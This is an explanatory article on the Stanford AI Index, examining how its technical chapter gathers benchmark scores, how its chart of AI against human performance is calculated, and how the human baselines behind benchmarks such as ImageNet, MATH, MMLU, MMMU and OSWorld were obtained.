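# The Stanford AI Index as a record of yearly AI capability gains, 2021 to 2026

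## What is the AI Index, and where do its performance figures come from?

The AI Index is a report on the state of artificial intelligence that Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) publishes almost every year. It covers research, investment, jobs, education, law and public opinion as well as the technology itself. In one chapter, "Technical Performance", the staff collect AI systems' scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, and describe the systems' progress in words. Newspapers and policymakers in the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union cite the report, according to the project's home page, Stanford HAI's *AI Index*. The newest edition came out in April 2026. It has 423 pages, according to SRI (2026), the research institute where the report's co-chair Raymond Perrault works, and the technical chapter takes up 58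 of them.

### Origins and editions

The AI Index grew out of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, or AI100, which Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research and his wife Mary endowed at Stanford. AI100 began in December 2014 and plans to convene a panel of experts about every five years, for at least a century, to assess the field and its effects on society. Five years is a long time in AI, so the organisers also wanted figures for the years between panels. *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence* (Grosz and Stone, 2018) describes the AI Index as a complementary effort that would supply these figures in annual reports.

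Yoav Shoham, a Stanford computer scientist, conceived the index and assembled its first steering committee. In *Towards the AI Index*, Shoham (2017) argued that opinions about AI diverged and nobody knew much for certain, so the debate needed a factual basis. The project would provide one openly and without profit. When Stanford News (2017) announced the launch on 30 November 2017, Shoham said that "in many ways, we are flying blind". Grosz and Stone date the first report to December.

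The project's first report, Stanford HAI's *The 2017 AI Index Report* (2017), separated "volume of activity", such as conference attendance and venture capital, from "technical performance", meaning how good the systems were. It also included a short list of areas in which AI had approached or passed human performance, and discussed why such comparisons are difficult.

The AI Index has nine editions, titled 2017, 2018, 2019 and 2021 through 2026. No edition is titled 2020 because the labelling changed. The AI Index (2018) appeared in December 2018. The AI Index (2021), which its editors introduced as the fourth edition, appeared in March 2021 and reported on 2020. An edition now mostly covers the calendar year before the one in its title.

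In the 2021 edition, the staff also expanded the technical chapter considerably and did more of their own analysis for it. They were responding to a survey of more than 140 readers in government, industry and academia about what to improve.

### Who writes it, steers it and pays for it

A small staff produces the AI Index. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026) lists Sha Sajadieh as lead and editor-in-chief and Loredana Fattorini as research manager, along with three affiliated researchers and two student researchers. The acknowledgments credit fifteen people for the technical chapter, including eight members of the steering committee. The writers used ChatGPT and Claude to polish and copy-edit their drafts.

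The steering committee leads the report, and several of its members have worked for companies that build AI models. In the 2026 edition, they include Jack Clark of Anthropic, James Manyika of Google, Juan Carlos Niebles of Stanford and Salesforce, and Shoham of Stanford and AI21 Labs. Clark's ties go back furthest. Clark worked at OpenAI when the Index launched in 2017, later co-founded Anthropic, and co-chaired the Index from 2019 to 2024.

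The membership changed in 2026. In January, Stanford HAI (2026) announced six new members, all from universities or non-profit research institutes. By late November, Stanford HAI's *People of AI Index* page listed Clark as emeritus and Silvio Savarese, chief scientist at Salesforce Research, as co-chair with Yolanda Gil of the University of Southern California.

People with a stake in the companies could influence which benchmarks the chapter includes and how favorably it describes results. The ties matter more for these choices than for the scores because the choices are harder to check. Readers can check most of the scores against public pages, and none of this is evidence that anyone altered a figure.

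The first report had funding from AI100, Google, Microsoft and the Chinese news platform Toutiao, according to Stanford News' *Stanford-led artificial intelligence index tracks emerging field*. Today HAI depends on philanthropic gifts and invites donors to support its work, including the Index. An unofficial wiki, Business Data Solutions' *AI Index*, lists the 2026 edition's funders as Google, OpenAI, the US National Science Foundation, the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, the data firm Quid and the IT company Infosys. This list is second-hand, but if it is right, two of the companies whose models the chapter compares also help pay for the report.

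### How the technical chapter is made

The AI Index staff choose benchmarks, collect scores that others have published, and chart them. For the 2026 edition they took scores from leaderboards (public tables that rank models on a test), public repositories, and AI companies' papers, blog posts and product releases. The chart for MMLU-Pro, a test of broad knowledge, reproduces the top of a leaderboard on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data. The staff contribute the selection, the wording and some arithmetic, most visibly in a chart that divides AI scores by human scores.

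The AI Index normally reports results that somebody else measured. The editors write, "The AI Index assumes that company-reported results are accurate." They repeat this assumption in the appendix, where they describe this way of collecting scores as standard practice.

A team this small would find it hard to avoid some such assumption, since retesting every leading model would take a lot of money and access. But the assumption fits poorly with the project's stated mission of providing "rigorously vetted" data, and the same chapter contains reasons to doubt it. Stanford HAI notes that outside evaluators have documented models doing worse in independent tests than their developers had reported. It adds that companies disclose less than they used to and prompt their models in non-standard ways, which makes comparisons between models unreliable. Copying figures can also introduce errors. The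 best score for reading analog clocks is 50.1% in the report's opening list of takeaways and 50.6% in the chapter.

Leaderboards have a different weakness in that they include only the models somebody has entered. The 2026 edition charts results on Video-MMMU, a test of how well a model learns from educational videos, and reports that no model had reached the human score as of 2025. The newest OpenAI and Google models in that chart are GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, but the same chapter also has results for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which are several generations newer. The statement therefore holds for the models on the leaderboard, but not necessarily for the best systems of 2025.

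The 2026 edition mainly covers 2025, but its editors describe the benchmark scores as current to early 2026. In March 2026, they exported the historical ratings from Arena, a public site where people compare two anonymous model answers and vote for one. The report followed on 13 April, the date of Lynch's (2026) summary in *Inside the AI Index*. Its newest numbers were a few weeks old at publication and will be about a year old when the next edition replaces them.

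The cut-off date also differs from chart to chart. The comparison with human performance ends with 2025, while the MMLU-Pro chart shows the leaderboard in early 2026. Lynch's summary says that the success rate of AI agents on the Terminal-Bench benchmark rose from 20% "in 2025" to 77.3% "today", but these two figures could be four months or more than a year apart. Calculating the rate of progress from such figures requires the date of each one.

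### The terms behind the figures

The MMLU-Pro benchmark, for example, has more than 12,000 multiple-choice questions from many subjects, each with ten possible answers. A model's score is the percentage it gets right. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro leads the chart in the 2026 edition with 91.2%. This is a raw score, meaning it has not been divided by a human result.

Differences between raw scores are measured in percentage points. The 2026 edition reports that scores on OSWorld, where an AI agent has to complete tasks on a real computer, rose from roughly 12% to 66.3%. That is a gain of about 54 percentage points. Calling it "a 54% improvement" would be wrong, because the score increased more than fivefold.

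A human baseline is the score a benchmark's users attribute to people. On Video-MMMU it is 74.4%, compared with 66% for the best model on the leaderboard. The baseline depends on which people took the test and under what conditions.

A benchmark is saturated when the top systems all score so high that it no longer separates them. MMLU-Pro was created because MMLU was becoming saturated. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo, were about 1 point apart on MMLU and 9 points apart on MMLU-Pro. By early 2026 MMLU-Pro was becoming saturated as well. The fifteen best models all scored 87% or above, with little more than 4 points between the first and the fifteenth.

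Contamination means that a model's training data includes test questions or answers. The model may then reproduce those answers, in which case its score overstates how well it would do on new questions. In 2025, critics suggested that Meta had trained its Llama 4 model on benchmark test data, which Meta disputed. Such accusations are hard to settle because outsiders can rarely inspect a leading model's training data.

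The test setup, which includes the prompts, the tools and the number of attempts a model gets, can change the model's score. On the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which measures how well models use outside software, xAI's Grok 4 scores 63% with ordinary text prompts and 61.4% in its function-calling mode, a built-in format for such requests. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scores 72.5% and 68.1% in the same two setups, which place it third and seventh among the fifteen entries in the chart. A company announcing a new model can choose which setup to report, and because the Index assumes that reported scores are accurate, it can include the resulting number unchanged.

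The last distinction is between open-weight and closed-weight models. A model's weights are the numbers it acquires in training, and they determine how it behaves. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model such as GLM-5, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Claude Opus 4.6 is a closed-weight model because Anthropic keeps its weights private and offers it only as a service. Outsiders can check an open-weight model's score years later by rerunning the test on exactly the same version, but a closed-weight model may have changed or been withdrawn by then.

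### An index without a single number

Despite its name, the AI Index has no single figure for AI capability. When the project launched in 2017, Stanford News compared it to GDP and the S&P 500, each of which condenses many transactions into one figure. But even the index's broadest performance chart, in the 2026 edition, shows eleven benchmarks as separate lines with no average. To merge them, the staff would have to decide how many points in image recognition should count as much as one point in mathematics. Any claim that AI improved by a certain amount last year, according to the AI Index, is therefore always based on one benchmark or a handful of them.

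The project does produce a composite score, but it measures the vibrancy of the AI field rather than the capability of AI systems. The 2017 report contained an experimental "AI Vibrancy Index", which combined trends in universities and industry to show how lively the field was. The project now uses the word for the Global AI Vibrancy Tool, a website that ranks countries. *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2024) defines vibrancy as the level of activity, development and impact of AI technologies within a country. The version it describes covers 36 countries and combines 42 indicators in eight groups, including research, the economy, education and public opinion. A panel of experts set the default weights, which users can change. Under the default weights, the United States ranked first for 2023, followed by China and the United Kingdom. Because the indicators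 include AI legislation and degree programmes, a country can rise in the ranking without any AI system improving its test scores.

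## How does the chart of AI against human performance work?

The broadest performance chart in the AI Index is titled "Select AI Index technical performance benchmarks vs. human performance". In the newest version, the horizontal axis covers 2012 to 2025, and the vertical axis shows AI performance as a percentage of the human baseline, from 0% to 120%. Each benchmark has its own line with one value per year, and a horizontal line at 100% marks the human baseline.

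The staff calculate each value with a single division, which Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) explains in the text before the chart and again in a footnote:

relative score = 100 × (best model score in the year ÷ human baseline)

According to the footnote, a value of 105% means a model performs "5% better than the human baseline". That is 5% of the human score, which is usually less than 5 percentage points. If people score 60% on a test, a model with a relative score of 105% has a raw score of 63%.

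Dividing each AI score by the human baseline puts tests with different units on one scale. This works only if a higher score is better and zero means no success. An error rate would produce a line that falls as systems improve. Arena scores have no meaningful zero, so a ratio between two of them would be hard to interpret.

### Which benchmarks are in the chart?

The AI Index has compared AI with people since its first report, long before it had this chart. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2019* (2019) has a section called "Human Level Performance Milestones". In Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023* (2023), human baselines appear on separate charts of raw scores. That edition's summary chart instead shows the percentage by which the best score on each benchmark improved since the benchmark's launch and over the past year. According to a footnote,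 these improvements should not be compared across benchmarks.

The combined chart first appeared a year later, in Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024), with nine lines. The chart has eight lines in Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) and eleven in the 2026 version.

| Benchmark | Task, as labelled in the chart | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
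| ImageNet (top-5) | Image classification | yes | yes | yes |
| VQA | Visual reasoning | yes | yes | yes |
| SuperGLUE | English language understanding | yes | yes | yes |
| SQuAD 2.0 | Medium-level reading comprehension | yes | yes | yes |
| MMLU | Multitask language understanding | yes | yes | yes |
| MATH | Competition-level mathematics | yes | yes | yes |
| SQuAD 1.1 | Basic-level reading comprehension | yes | dropped | no |
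| aNLI | Natural language inference | yes | dropped | no |
| VCR | Visual commonsense reasoning | yes | dropped | no |
| GPQA Diamond | PhD-level science questions | no | added | yes |
| MMMU | Multimodal understanding and reasoning | no | added | yes |
| OSWorld | Agent multimodal computer use | no | no | added |
| AIME | Mathematical reasoning | no | no | added |
| SWE-bench Verified | Autonomous software engineering | no | no | added |
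| Number of lines | | 9 | 8 | 11 |

Six benchmarks appear in all three versions. In the 2025 edition, Stanford HAI says it added GPQA Diamond and MMMU to show progress on very difficult cognitive tasks, but gives no reason for the three removals. One of the removed benchmarks, VCR, still has its own section in that year's chapter, so the staff were still following it. The text also describes the chart as covering eight benchmarks and "11 tasks". The "11" looks like a mistake, because the team chose one benchmark per task and Voronoi's redrawn version, *Comparing AI vs. Human Performance in Technical Tasks*, lists eight.

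The choice of benchmarks affects how complete AI's lead appears. The 2025 chapter reports that AI systems solve 35.5% of the problems in BigCodeBench, a programming test on which the human standard is 97%. That is a relative score of 37%, far below any the team reports for the year's best systems on the charted tests, but the chart omits BigCodeBench. The 2026 chart also omits two tests on which AI trails people. On GAIA, which sets multi-step questions for AI assistants, the best system scores 74.5% and people score 92%, for a relative score of 81%. On ClockBench, the test of reading analog clocks, the relative score is about 56%. However, AI outscores people on another omitted test, LongBench v2, which measures understanding of long documents. The best model scores 57.7% and human experts working under a 15-minute limit score 53.7%, which would put AI at 107%.

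The best-known claim about the 2025 chart is that "there are very few task categories where human ability surpasses AI". Russell Wald, HAI's executive director, repeated it at a conference in Singapore in July 2025, according to Fortune (2025). The claim fairly describes the chart's eight lines, but the chart does not show that it holds for tasks in general, because the team picked the categories and could have picked others on which AI was well behind.

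### Three examples from the 2026 chapter

The printed chart has no numbers on its lines, but later sections of the 2026 chapter give both a top score and a human baseline for three of the eleven benchmarks. For those three, readers can divide the score by the baseline.

GPQA Diamond consists of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. The best AI score in 2025 was 93.0%, and the baseline, from expert human validators, is 81.2%. Dividing the score by the baseline gives 114.5%. Stanford HAI also describes this lead as 12 percentage points. The two figures are consistent because the exact difference is 11.8 points, which is 14.5% of 81.2.

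MMMU has college-level questions that combine text with diagrams, tables and other images. The leading model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 88.21%, compared with 88.60% for the best human expert. That gives it a relative score of 99.6%, just below the human line.

On OSWorld, a test of how well AI agents use computers, Claude Opus 4.5 completed 66.3% of the tasks, compared with about 72% for computer science students. Its relative score is therefore about 92%. The gap of less than 6 percentage points is about 8% of the students' score.

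The MMMU example also shows how much a line can depend on the year assigned to a single model. The chapter's MMMU chart groups the top-scoring model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, with the models of 2025, although another chart in the same chapter dates it to February 2026. The next-best model, Gemini 3 Flash, is from December 2025 and scored 87.63%. Using that score instead would lower the relative score for 2025 to 98.9%.

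The choice of baseline has a larger effect. In the 2025 edition, Stanford HAI compared models on MMMU with a human score of 82.6%. OpenAI's o1 scored 78.2%, which is 94.7% of that baseline but only 88.3% of the newer one. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview would be at 106.8% if the staff had kept the older baseline. Whether AI has passed people on MMMU depends on which human score is used.

The formula also reproduces values from the 2025 chart. The bank MUFG redrew that chart with numbers, and MUFG's *AI Performance vs. Humans* (2025) includes the values 109%, 108%, 102% and 95%. These match the results for four benchmarks:

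- MATH: the best system was 7.9 points above the human baseline, which New Atlas gives as 90%. A score of 97.9% divided by 90% is 109%.
- GPQA Diamond: OpenAI's o3 scored 87.7%, and 87.7 ÷ 81.2 is 108%.
- SuperGLUE: the best score was 91.3 and the baseline 89.8, which gives 102%.
- MMMU: o1's 78.2% divided by 82.6% is 95%.

The SuperGLUE score already appeared in the 2023 edition as the best result of 2022, so a line can reach the right side of the chart without any recent progress on the test.

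### Why do the lines flatten?

No model can get more than 100% of the questions right, so each line has a maximum of 100% divided by the human baseline. This maximum is lower for tests on which people score higher. For GPQA Diamond, where the human baseline is 81.2%, it is about 123%.

| Benchmark | Human baseline | Highest possible relative score |
|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | about 72% | about 139% |
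| GPQA Diamond | 81.2% | 123% |
| MMMU | 88.6% | 113% |
| MATH | 90% | 111% |

A line on the chart has to flatten as it approaches the benchmark's maximum score, even if the AI systems it tracks are improving as fast as ever in other ways. Readers can easily mistake this for a slowdown in AI. Questions with wrong answer keys can make a line flatten earlier, because a model that answers them correctly gets no credit.

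Two lines can also end at nearly the same height when one benchmark leaves much more room for improvement than the other. In the 2025 chart, MATH ended at 109% and GPQA Diamond at 108%, but the best system on MATH got about 2 problems in 100 wrong, while the best on GPQA Diamond got about 12 in 100 wrong.

The human baseline also affects how steep a line is. One more correct answer per 100 questions raises the relative score by 1.1 points on MATH and by 1.4 points on OSWorld. The same gain in raw score therefore looks about a quarter larger on OSWorld, because people score lower on it.

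### How much of a score is guessing?

GPQA Diamond offers four answers per question, so a system with no knowledge of science would get about 25% right by guessing at random. The chart divides scores by the human baseline of 81.2%, which would put this system at about 31% of human performance.

Random guessing earns almost nothing on MATH because a system has to produce the answer itself, so the starting points of the MATH and GPQA Diamond lines are hard to compare. In MUFG's version, MATH begins at 8% and GPQA Diamond at 48%. The GPQA Diamond figure corresponds to a raw score of 38.8% in 2023, only about 14 points better than guessing.

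One way to correct for this is to subtract the guessing score from both the model's score and the human baseline before dividing:

corrected relative score = 100 × (model score − 25) ÷ (human baseline − 25)

With this correction, GPQA Diamond starts at about 25% in 2023 instead of 48% and reaches 121% in 2025 instead of 114.5%. The staff's simpler formula makes early systems look better than they were and, in this case, understates how much they improved. The correction does not change when a line crosses 100%, because a model that matches the human score has a relative score of 100% under both formulas.

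### How can a small rise hide a large improvement?

When scores on a test are close to the maximum, errors can fall sharply while the score barely rises. The clearest case is ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. The chart uses top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if the right label is among the model's five best guesses. The usual human baseline is about 95%.

If one model labels 95% of the images correctly and a later one labels 99% correctly, the relative score rises from 100% to about 104%, which is barely visible on an axis that runs to 120%. But the number of errors falls by 80%, from 5 in every 100 images to 1. AI passed the human baseline on this benchmark in 2015, according to Stanford HAI, and after that the line could rise by only about 5 more points.

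GPQA Diamond shows the same effect with actual results. Its relative score rose by about 60 points between 2023 and 2024, from 48% to 108%, and then by only 6.5 points in 2025. The slowdown looks smaller when measured by wrong answers. The share of questions that the best model got wrong fell from 61.2% to 12.3% in the first year, and then to 7.0% in the second, a reduction of more than two-fifths.

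The error rate is often the more useful number for someone who wants to use a system without checking every answer, though it depends on how strictly the test counts errors. The 2023 edition uses ImageNet's top-1 accuracy, which counts only the model's first guess. The best system scored 91.0% in 2022, so it got 9 images in 100 wrong on a task that looks solved in the combined chart.

### Does any single system match people on every test?

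Each value in the chart comes from the model that did best on that benchmark that year. Different models can lead on different benchmarks, so all eleven lines could be above 100% without any one model having matched people on all eleven tests.

In the worked examples, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 has the best result on OSWorld, and a Google model leads on MMMU. Claude Opus 4.5 in thinking mode scored 82.95% on MMMU, which is 94% of the human baseline, compared with 99.6% for the Google model. A chart of Claude Opus 4.5 alone would therefore have a lower MMMU line than the one Stanford HAI printed.

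Using the best result on each test was a bigger problem in the chart's earlier years, when many records belonged to specialised systems. Stanford HAI noted in the 2023 edition that many image classifiers could not understand written text. In the 2025 edition, it reported that one model often handles every language task, and sometimes images as well. The chart now comes closer to showing what a single system can do, but it cannot show how close on its own.

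The human baselines also come from different people on different tests, and some are averages while others are the best individual result. Few people could match the baselines in all three of graduate-level science, competition mathematics and software engineering. A system that fell slightly short of every baseline might still have a wider range of abilities than any one person.

### Is the chart worth having?

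The chart sets AI scores against human scores, which helps general readers compare results across tests. A score of 66.3% on OSWorld means little to somebody who has never heard of the test, and it is hard to compare with 93.0% on a science exam. The chart shows that AI is ahead of the experts on the exam and behind the students on OSWorld, which tests computer use. The 2023 edition had much of the information needed for such a chart, but readers had to collect it from several charts. By its raw scores, for example, AI was at 104% of the human baseline on VQA, which asks questions about images, and at 89% on VCR, which also requires the system to pick the reason for its answer.

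The chart also shows roughly when AI passed people on each test. In the 2024 edition, Stanford HAI dates this to 2015 for image classification, 2017 for basic reading comprehension, 2020 for visual reasoning and 2021 for natural language inference. These dates depend on the accuracy of the underlying records, and the last one conflicts with the 2023 edition. According to that edition, no system beat the human baseline on aNLI, the benchmark for natural language inference, until 2022.

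The slopes of the chart's lines are less informative than the points where they cross the human baseline. New Atlas, a technology magazine, pointed out that the newest tests in the 2024 chart had almost vertical lines. The MATH line does rise from 8% of the human baseline in 2021 to 94% in 2023. But researchers create new benchmarks because systems have outgrown the old ones, so new lines tend to start low. Stanford HAI observed in the same edition that scores on most benchmarks rise a lot soon after the benchmark is introduced and less later. This pattern would produce steep new lines beside flat old ones even if the underlying systems improved at a steady pace.

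The chart's most important limit is that it can include only some kinds of task. In the 2026 edition, Stanford HAI cautions that the chart covers tasks that "can be structurally evaluated" and may not capture everything that AI needs in real use. Benchmarks work best when a task has a definite right answer, such as the label of a photograph. They are harder to build for work that AI systems do with people, because people behave differently and many outcomes can be acceptable. In Stanford HAI's *AI Benchmarks Hit Saturation* (2023), Vanessa Parli, a member of the Index's steering committee, said that ChatGPT did well on some benchmarks but still gave wrong answers and was difficult to interact with.

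None of the chart's eleven lines covers physical work either. The 2026 chapter reports that robots succeed at only 12% of real household tasks. Researchers struggle to score such work in a repeatable way because rooms, objects and robots vary so much.

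## Where do the human baselines come from?

For most lines in the AI Index's chart, the human baseline comes from the researchers who created the benchmark. They wanted a reference point for the AI systems of the day, and the people they tested differed greatly from one benchmark to another. The table lists the human scores they published, except for GPQA Diamond and SuperGLUE as a whole, where it uses the AI Index's figures.

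| Benchmark | Who the people were | Conditions | Human score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (top-5) | One trained annotator | 1,500 images, about a minute each | 94.9% |
| SQuAD 2.0 | Crowd workers, about five per question | One minute per question, majority vote | 86.9% exact match, 89.5% F1 |
| SuperGLUE | Mostly crowd workers | Different for each task, often only 100 questions | 89.8 |
| VQA | People answering questions about photographs | Answers had to match word for word | 83.3% agreement |
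| MMLU | Nobody: an estimate for experts | Exam statistics and educated guesses | 89.8% |
| MATH | Best of six university students | 20 problems in one hour, calculating by hand | 90% |
| GPQA Diamond | "Expert human validators" | Not given in the AI Index | 81.2% |
| MMMU | 90 college seniors, three per subject | Textbooks allowed, no internet search | 76.2% (worst), 82.6% (medium), 88.6% (best) |
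| OSWorld | Computer science students, number not given | Unfamiliar software, median of 112 seconds per task | 72.4% |
| AIME | Not given with the chart | Not given with the chart | Not given with the chart |

### How few people can set a baseline?

The usual ImageNet human baseline of about 95% is the score of one person, annotator A1 in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky et al., 2014). Two annotators, A1 and A2, labelled photographs on a web page that listed all 1,000 categories with 13 example pictures for each. Like the AI systems, they could give up to five labels per photograph. A1 practised on 500 images, then labelled 1,500 test images and got 5.1% wrong. A2 practised on only 100, then labelled 258 and got 12.0% wrong.

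Annotator A1's main difficulty was choosing the right category, not seeing the image clearly. Of A1's errors, 37% involved fine distinctions, such as those between ImageNet's more than 120 dog breeds, and another 24% occurred because A1 did not think of the right category. Untrained people do even worse because they do not know which categories exist.

The date when AI passed people on ImageNet also depends on A1. The 2024 edition of the AI Index gives it as 2015. In *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015), researchers reported an error rate of 4.94%, which they believed was the first published result to beat A1's 5.1%. The difference is less than 0.2 percentage points, while a human error rate measured on 1,500 images has a margin of error of about 1.1 points either way. AI was already ahead of A2 in 2014, when the winning system, GoogLeNet, had an estimated error rate of 5.8% on A2's images,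 less than half of A2's. The 2015 paper cautioned that its result did not show machines to be better than people at recognising objects in general.

Some of the official labels are also wrong, so a person can recognise an object correctly and still lose a point. Russakovsky and colleagues found wrong labels on about 5 of A1's 1,500 images, or 0.3%. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled ImageNet's validation set and judged about 12% of the original labels incorrect. They also found that a third of the images belonged in more than one category. The two error rates are not directly comparable because the checks covered different images and the later one was much more thorough.

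The MATH baseline comes from an even smaller test. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) reports the scores of six university students who had an hour to solve 20 problems by hand. They solved 8, 13, 14, 15, 18 and 18. One of the two who solved 18 had won three gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and the other had qualified several times for the US national olympiad. Their score of 90% became the baseline, although the average of the six was 72%.

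With only 20 problems, each one is worth 5 percentage points. The gold medallist's mistakes were all small arithmetic slips. One fewer would have raised the baseline to 95% and lowered the last MATH value in the 2025 chart from 109% to 103%. With the average student as the baseline, the same AI result would be 137%, and AI would have passed the baseline by 2023. The MATH line stood at 94% that year, a raw score of about 85%, which is 118% of the average student's score.

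Hendrycks and colleagues called their comparison "rough but informative" and noted that an expert with enough time could in theory solve every problem. A baseline set that way would be 100%, which no AI system could exceed.

### What do crowd workers' scores measure?

Crowd workers are people who do small tasks online for pay. Their scores depend on how carefully they work and on how researchers combine their answers.

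SQuAD 2.0 consists of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, and roughly half the test questions have no answer in the text. For *Know What You Don't Know*, Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018) paid crowd workers $10.50 an hour to highlight each answer or mark the question as unanswerable, and asked them to spend a minute on each question. They collected an average of 4.8 answers per question and scored the majority answer. It matched the official answer exactly for 86.9% of questions and scored 89.5% on F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping words.

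This score comes from a small group's vote, which removes many individual mistakes. For the older SQuAD 1.1, the researchers scored a single worker's answer, which Rajpurkar and colleagues thought probably underestimated human accuracy. The 2024 chart had a line for each version, so it compared AI with one worker on SQuAD 1.1 and with a group's vote on SQuAD 2.0.

SuperGLUE combines several language tasks into one overall score. Wang and colleagues (2019), in *SuperGLUE*, trained crowd workers, kept those who matched or beat the median worker, and took the majority of five answers. They paid an average of $23.75 an hour. But they used this procedure for only six of the ten tasks, according to Tedeschi, Bos, Declerck and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, a critical study of human baselines in language research.

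The other four human scores came from earlier papers with different methods. The score for RTE, where people judge whether one sentence follows from another, comes from *Human vs. Muppet* (Nangia and Bowman, 2019), which had already noted that the human baselines for GLUE, SuperGLUE's predecessor, came from substantially different methods. For ReCoRD, a reading test, 2,257 crowd workers earned about $3.60 an hour. For WiC, where people decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, the researchers averaged individual scores instead of taking a vote. The overall baseline of 89.8 combines scores from all of these methods.

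On VQA, the human score measures how well people agree with each other. In *VQA*, Antol, Agrawal and colleagues (2015) found 83.3% agreement on real photographs. They required exact matches, so a synonym or a plural counted as disagreement. Agreement was above 95% on yes/no questions and below 76% on the rest. People may therefore have scored below 100% partly because they chose different words for the same answer. An AI system trained on many such answers can learn which word people use most often, and could outscore a typical person without understanding the picture any better.

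The printed chart does not show which human score the VQA line uses, and the dates suggest that more than one is in use. According to the 2024 edition, AI surpassed people on visual reasoning in 2020. Yet *Achieving Human Parity on Visual Question Answering* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2021), a November 2021 paper from a team at Alibaba, still presented results similar to or slightly better than people's as an achievement. A different human baseline could explain the one-year gap.

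### Which baselines did nobody score?

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects, and reported two human figures for it. One comes from crowd workers without special training, who got 34.5% of the questions right, where random guessing gets 25%.

The other figure, 89.8%, is an estimate of what experts would score, and it equals the SuperGLUE baseline only by coincidence. For subjects with questions from real exams, Hendrycks and colleagues used the 95th-percentile score of people who took the exam. On the US medical licensing exams, that score was around 87%. Where they had no such statistics, they made "an educated guess". The overall figure describes a team of strong candidates, each answering questions in their own field.

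The AI Index's chart must be using the expert estimate as its human baseline, because OpenAI's GPT-3 would have been above the top of the chart in 2020 if the baseline were the crowd workers' score. GPT-3 scored 43.9% that year, which is 127% of the crowd workers' score and 49% of the expert estimate.

Stanford HAI gives less detail about the human baseline for GPQA Diamond. It attributes the 81.2% to "expert human validators" but does not say how many there were or how much time they had. The best AI system scored almost 12 percentage points higher, a large lead over a group that the AI Index hardly describes.

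In the 2026 edition, Stanford HAI lists AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students, among the benchmarks on which AI has "reached or approached the human benchmark", but neither the chart nor the text around it gives a human score. The same is true of SWE-bench Verified. The 90% baseline from MATH cannot be used for AIME, because MATH draws on several competitions and AIME problems belong to the hardest of its five levels. Real contestants' results could serve as the baseline, but someone would still have to choose between the average contestant and the best.

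### When did AI pass people on MMMU?

MMMU is the best case for testing how much the choice matters, because its creators published three human scores. Yue, Ni and colleagues (2023) recruited 90 college seniors, three in each of 30 subjects. Each student answered the 30 questions in their own subject, out of 900 in total. They could use their textbooks but not search the internet.

The "best human expert" score in the 2026 edition therefore combines the results of at least 30 students, because no student answered questions in another subject and the score covers all 900 questions. The 88.6% probably combines the best student's results in each subject, though Yue and colleagues do not say this explicitly in their description of the test. The students were undergraduates, and Yue and colleagues warned that MMMU scores cannot be translated directly into a rank among skilled adults.

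The 2025 edition uses the medium human score as its baseline, and the 2026 edition uses the best. In its section on MMMU, Stanford HAI gives no reason for the change. The table compares all three human scores with those of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and o1, the 2025 edition's model for 2024.

| Human baseline | o1, raw score 78.2% | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, raw score 88.21% | When AI passed people |
|---|---|---|---|
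| Worst, 76.2% | 102.6% | 115.8% | 2024 |
| Medium, 82.6% | 94.7% | 106.8% | 2025 |
| Best, 88.6% | 88.3% | 99.6% | Not by February 2026 |

The medium score suits a comparison of AI with typical final-year students in the subject, and the best score suits a comparison with strong ones. Even against the best students, the remaining gap is fewer than four questions out of 900, well within the margin of error.

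The human score on *OSWorld* may be low for a different reason. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested computer science students who had basic computer skills but had never used the programs in the test, which include an image editor and a spreadsheet. The students completed 72.4% of the tasks. The median task took them just under two minutes, although many took 15 minutes or longer. Of the 369 tasks, 30 are deliberately impossible, often because they ask for a feature that does not exist, and the right response is to say so. People new to a program cannot easily tell whether a feature is missing or they just haven't found it.

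Someone who works with these programs every day would probably do better. If experienced users hypothetically completed 90% of the tasks, the best AI agent in the 2026 edition would be at 74% of the human baseline instead of 92%. "Close to human level" on OSWorld means close to the level of students who are seeing the software for the first time.

### How sound are claims that AI is "superhuman"?

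Tedeschi and colleagues compared the best AI systems with people on eight popular language benchmarks and found that the systems scored higher on six. They then looked at how researchers had obtained the human scores for SuperGLUE and SQuAD, and concluded that the evidence did not support calling the systems superhuman.

Their most serious objection is that people and systems were often scored on different sets of questions. On most SuperGLUE tasks, systems answered every test question, while people answered only a small sample. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, people answered 100 questions, about 3% of the test, and scored 89.0%. The best of the five leading systems scored 92.4%. A human score based on 100 questions has a margin of error of about 6 points, so the system's lead could be due to chance.

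Errors in the answer keys can also lower human scores more than AI scores. In a SuperGLUE task called MultiRC, one question asks what factors change the motion of an object. The official key marks "Mass of the object" as true and "The object's mass" as false, so a person who answers consistently has to get one of them wrong. An AI system trained on similar questions can sometimes match the key by picking up accidental patterns in the data. People trailed the best system by the most on MultiRC, at 81.8 to 89.6, though bad labels are only one possible cause. Tedeschi and colleagues could not find out what the human annotators had been paid, and suspected that low pay may have lowered some human scores.

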